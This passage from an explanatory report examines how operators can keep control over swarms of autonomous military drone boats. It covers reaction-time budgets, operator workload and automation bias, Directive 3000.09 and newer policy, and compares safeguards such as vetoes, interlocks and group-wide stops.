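| The operator notices it and starts to respond | 2.5 s | 45 m |
| The operator works out which boat it concerns and what to do | 3.0 s | 54 m |
| The command reaches the boat | 0.5 s | 9 m |
| The autonomy software passes it to the hull controls | 0.5 s | 9 m |
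| Total | 8.0 s | 144 m |

The 2.5 seconds is the time American highway designers allow for a driver to notice a hazard and brake. A message relayed by a satellite in high orbit takes at least a quarter of a second, so half a second allows for some processing. The other times are assumptions that favour the operator, who is already at the console and decides in three seconds. Even so, the boat crosses the 80 metres more than three seconds before it begins to respond.

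The boat then needs another 162 metres to stop if it slows by 1 metre per second every second, which makes 306 metres in all. Even an instant command would come too late to stop it within 80 metres. With the eight-second delay, it could stop within 80 metres only if it had been travelling at 13.5 knots or less. A sharp turn might avoid an obstacle in less space, but the operator would have to know which side was clear.

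The boats' own software therefore has to be the last protection against a collision between neighbouring boats, while the operator deals with problems that develop more slowly. The operator has almost three minutes to stop a group heading at 35 knots for a shipping lane 3 kilometres away. That is enough for an alert operator with a clear display, but real crews have taken longer. The silence on the night *Gettysburg* fired lasted five minutes, in which a boat at that speed would cover 5.4 kilometres.

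### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure they call fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

If each boat works alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 boats. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the boats ask for help one after another. If their requests arrive at random, the operator falls behind with far fewer:

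| Boats | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator turns to a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 s |
| 15 | 75% | 45 s |
| 18 | 90% | 2 min 15 s |

A common-cause failure is much worse, since all the boats may send requests at once. If 30 boats did so, the last would wait more than 14 minutes.

Swarm designers try to avoid this queue by having the operator command the group as a whole. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface from DARPA's OFFSET programme. The operator commands the swarm with a touchscreen gesture, which takes the same effort for ten rovers as for 100. Software turns the gesture into a map of where the swarm should concentrate, and every rover receives the same map and works out its own next movement. The operator then watches plots of the swarm's progress, a display of the rovers' positions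 and whatever is in direct view.

In its second-to-last field experiment, another OFFSET team tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that by the later experiments, the team could consistently deploy large swarms using mission-level objectives.

In *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of one such operator, a team's swarm commander in the final OFFSET experiment. The estimate combined several components, such as mental and physical effort. It frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots in the field, but weaker evidence about most soldiers, because the results come from one team's commander.

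Completing a mission is also weak evidence about overrides, because a commander can do so without noticing that one robot has failed. Commanders are probably most likely to miss a failure when they are overloaded. The plots on a swarm interface may not help, since losing one boat in 30 barely changes the group's total progress. A test of supervision would have to introduce failures without warning and measure how many the operator caught and how quickly.

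Newer studies are trying to separate the effect of the number of robots from other causes of operator strain. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how changes in that number affect the operator's workload. Related experiments have examined whether a swarm's size and speed alter a person's sense of time, which could matter to someone with only seconds to act.

### When intervening too early does harm

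A quick intervention can also make things worse. Walker and colleagues (2012) had people guide a simulated swarm through a foraging task while messages between operator and swarm were delayed. Operators benefited from letting the swarm settle before giving it a new command, an effect the researchers called "neglect benevolence". A display that predicted the swarm's movement also reduced the harm from the delay.

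The ring of 30 boats from the earlier discussion of consensus shows why waiting can help. When the boats turn to a shared heading, their most persistent disagreement takes about 23 seconds to shrink by 63%. After ten seconds, 65% of it remains, even though every boat is working properly. If an operator mistakes this for a failure and orders another heading, the boats have to start again. If the operator's information is also out of date, repeated corrections can push the group back and forth, much as old messages between boats do.

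If the operator waits for the ring to remove 95% of the disagreement, which takes 69 seconds, the boats travel about 1.2 kilometres at 35 knots. During the first ten seconds, a group that is settling may look the same on the screen as one that has failed. A display could plot the disagreement alongside the curve expected of a group that is settling, to help the operator tell the two apart sooner.

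The finding concerns commands that steer a swarm towards a goal. If boats are about to hit a ferry, the operator should stop them whether or not the swarm has settled. It would make sense to have separate controls for steering and stopping. The console could warn an operator who tries to redirect an unsettled swarm, but it should never delay a stop.

### Automation bias in Patriot and Aegis crews

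Even with time to spare, a person may not intervene, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of this, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. People also get little practice at disagreeing with a reliable machine. If a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an operator handles 20 a shift, the operator encounters an error about once every ten shifts.

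The study, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two have similar automatic functions:

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | One automatic mode | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately: one sends IFF queries, one assigns identities and one removes false tracks |
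| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The services used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even while the software does too. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty and advised them to have as many aircraft as possible check an unidentified contact. But it also told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct reply.

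Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's rules and training favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human judgement. Neither approach prevented disasters. The researchers treat the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of bias against the machine because, in their account, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. But the reused track number may explain the crew's error instead. A month after the study appeared, the Aegis crew of another Navy ship, the *Gettysburg*, fired on friendly jets.

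The comparison is not a controlled test, because Aegis has more people to check a track than the two soldiers in a Patriot van, the systems often face different threats, and each has had only a few accidents. It does support the narrower point that a military service can give much the same machine a great deal of human checking or very little. Kahn and colleagues therefore recommend qualification standards for operators and regular reviews of the rules as the technology changes.

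The form of the warnings matters too. The study also discusses Air France flight 447, where a rush of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that their aircraft had stalled. A console that shows 30 separate alarms for one jammed satellite signal could confuse an operator in the same way. Grouping these alarms into one message, "all boats have lost position", would help, provided the operator could still find a single boat with a different problem.

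### Has human control become nominal?

Some researchers think that better training and displays will not be enough. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined the operators' role in failures of four of them. They argue that human control has become meaningless in some situations because the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to deliberate. Control has also shrunk over decades, as each newly automated task moved people from directing the system to watching it.

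At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts believe this widespread practice has led governments to accept a small human role without openly deciding to. They fear it will undercut talks at the United Nations about requiring "meaningful human control" by law. In their view, operators have such control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's decisions. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want international law to make these conditions binding.

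The main reply is that a person has no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. In its 2002 guidance, which Kahn and colleagues quote, the Army warned that once Patriot has classified a target as a ballistic missile, the time for decisions is "very limited". A missile can cross the effective range of a ship's Phalanx gun in under five seconds, less than the operator's share of the time budget above. Requiring approval for each Phalanx shot would often mean losing the ship. On this view, the crew exercises control earlier, by deciding whether to switch on automatic mode and against which kinds of target.

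The disagreement is about whether that earlier decision counts as control over the shots that follow. It seems to count if the crew can foresee what the weapon will fire at, as a crew alone on the open sea nearly can. *Jarrett*'s crew did not foresee that a neighbouring ship's chaff would set off their gun. Bode and Watts treat what people can do at the moment of use as decisive, and the *Jarrett* case shows why earlier limits may not be enough.

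The argument that people have too little time to intervene also applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the British account, and lacked independent information more than time. Operators supervising a group of boats searching a harbour have longer still. On the other side, Bode and Watts studied failures in detail, which cannot show how often operators correct a machine. The Patriot crew that checked its flight data and held fire in 2003 had more than nominal control.

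### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on these questions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Designers and reviewers decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

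The directive is more specific about ending an engagement. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't set a limit in seconds, so designers need a time budget for each system to check whether it complies.

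An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense wants designers to reduce the probability and consequences of these engagements to acceptable levels, which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk. Consoles must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The Patriot launchers of 2003 would have had trouble meeting that requirement. Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include many coordination failures.

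Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach the field, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent need. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at equipment and not at people. Supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend deployed autonomous vessels are also exempt. A group of drone boats that automatically shot down incoming drones could therefore go into service without the senior review, even though it might start the kind of exchange between two automated forces that no one can fully test in advance.

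The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it probably did not cover the boats in the Navy's 2025 tests, even though one of them capsized a crewed vessel.

The rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early October. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule, and argues that the official definition should cover the whole chain that leads to an attack. That would suit groups better than the current focus on single weapon systems, because one boat may find a target and another fire at it.

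The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning AI that people can monitor and correct. It also aims to prevent any company or adversary from disabling, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. The military therefore has to control any stop function, and a manufacturer could not keep a private one. At the same time, the memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

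A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to the defence secretary, warning that a rushed update which weakened safeguards or reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident, because it could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces. He wrote before anyone had published new text, so he was arguing about speed, and his letter is not evidence that the safeguards have become weaker. Senators have also been working on their own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

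NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of Pentagon targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 but is not public. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, but it is unclear how long the official's assurance will hold.

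### Comparing ways to keep control

Designers can build in human control at several points, and each method catches different failures:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each attack | A wrong target that the person can recognise | A wrong target that looks right on the display; harm from movements that need no approval | No attack |
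| Veto | An obvious error, if the person is free to judge it | Errors that come faster than the person can judge them | The attack goes ahead |
| Limits on area and time | A group that strays or does not stop | A wrong target inside the limits; a false position | The limits still apply |
| Physical interlock | A mistaken message or a software error | Anything that happens after someone releases it | The interlock still works |
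| Group-wide stop | Unforeseen behaviour, including coordination failures | Harm that no one notices in time | No stop |

When an operator is too busy to review an attack in time, a system that requires approval holds the attack and may lose the target, while a system that gives the operator only a veto lets the attack go ahead unexamined. Suppose the operator with 15 boats, who is busy 75% of the time and needs 30 seconds for each request, has 30 seconds to veto each attack. If the operator works through every request in order, only the 25% that arrive at a free moment get a full review in time. Extending the window to one minute raises this to 53%.

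Limits on area and time work without a communications link or an alert operator. They limit the damage because a boat travelling at 35 knots with a ten-minute limit can cover no more than 10.8 kilometres before it has to stop or ask for instructions. An area limit depends on the boat knowing its position, so spoofing that shifts its estimated position by 200 metres shifts the boundary by the same distance. A time limit that runs on the boat's own clock is harder to defeat.

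A physical interlock, such as a pin that keeps a motor disconnected, gives the strongest protection against the kind of mistaken message that unlocked the drone boat in June 2025, because no radio command can remove it. But someone has to release it by hand, and it gives no protection once the boat is under way. It suits transport, towing and work in harbour.

The group-wide stop is the only method in the table that doesn't require anyone to predict what might go wrong. Someone who sees two boats endlessly giving way to each other, or a whole formation beginning to swing, can halt the group without knowing the cause. But stopping is safe only if the boats' fallback behaviours are safe together. The boats also need to verify a signature on the command, or an enemy could send it.

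A group can also be designed to carry on only while it receives a regular permission to continue, with each boat starting its fallback when the permission expires. Unlike an ordinary stop command, this works even when the radio link is broken. If each permission lasts ten seconds, a boat at 35 knots travels at most 180 metres after receiving its last one before it starts to respond. But an enemy could halt the whole group by jamming the radio, so a force might use this method in peacetime exercises and rely in combat on limits on where and how long the group can operate.

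In a harbour search, these methods can be combined with little conflict. Interlocks could keep the boats passive until they were clear of the marina, and limits set at launch could confine them to the harbour throughout the search. Their own software would prevent collisions, and a person would approve any use of explosives. The group-wide stop would cover anything the designers had not foreseen. It should be available at the console and on the nearby support boats, since the people closest to a failure may notice it first.

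A navy could then test the whole sequence in an exercise by introducing a fault without telling the operators and measuring the time until every boat was safe. The measured time would replace the assumed eight seconds. The results should include times for the slowest boat and the slowest crew, because an average would hide the cases in which the override came too late.
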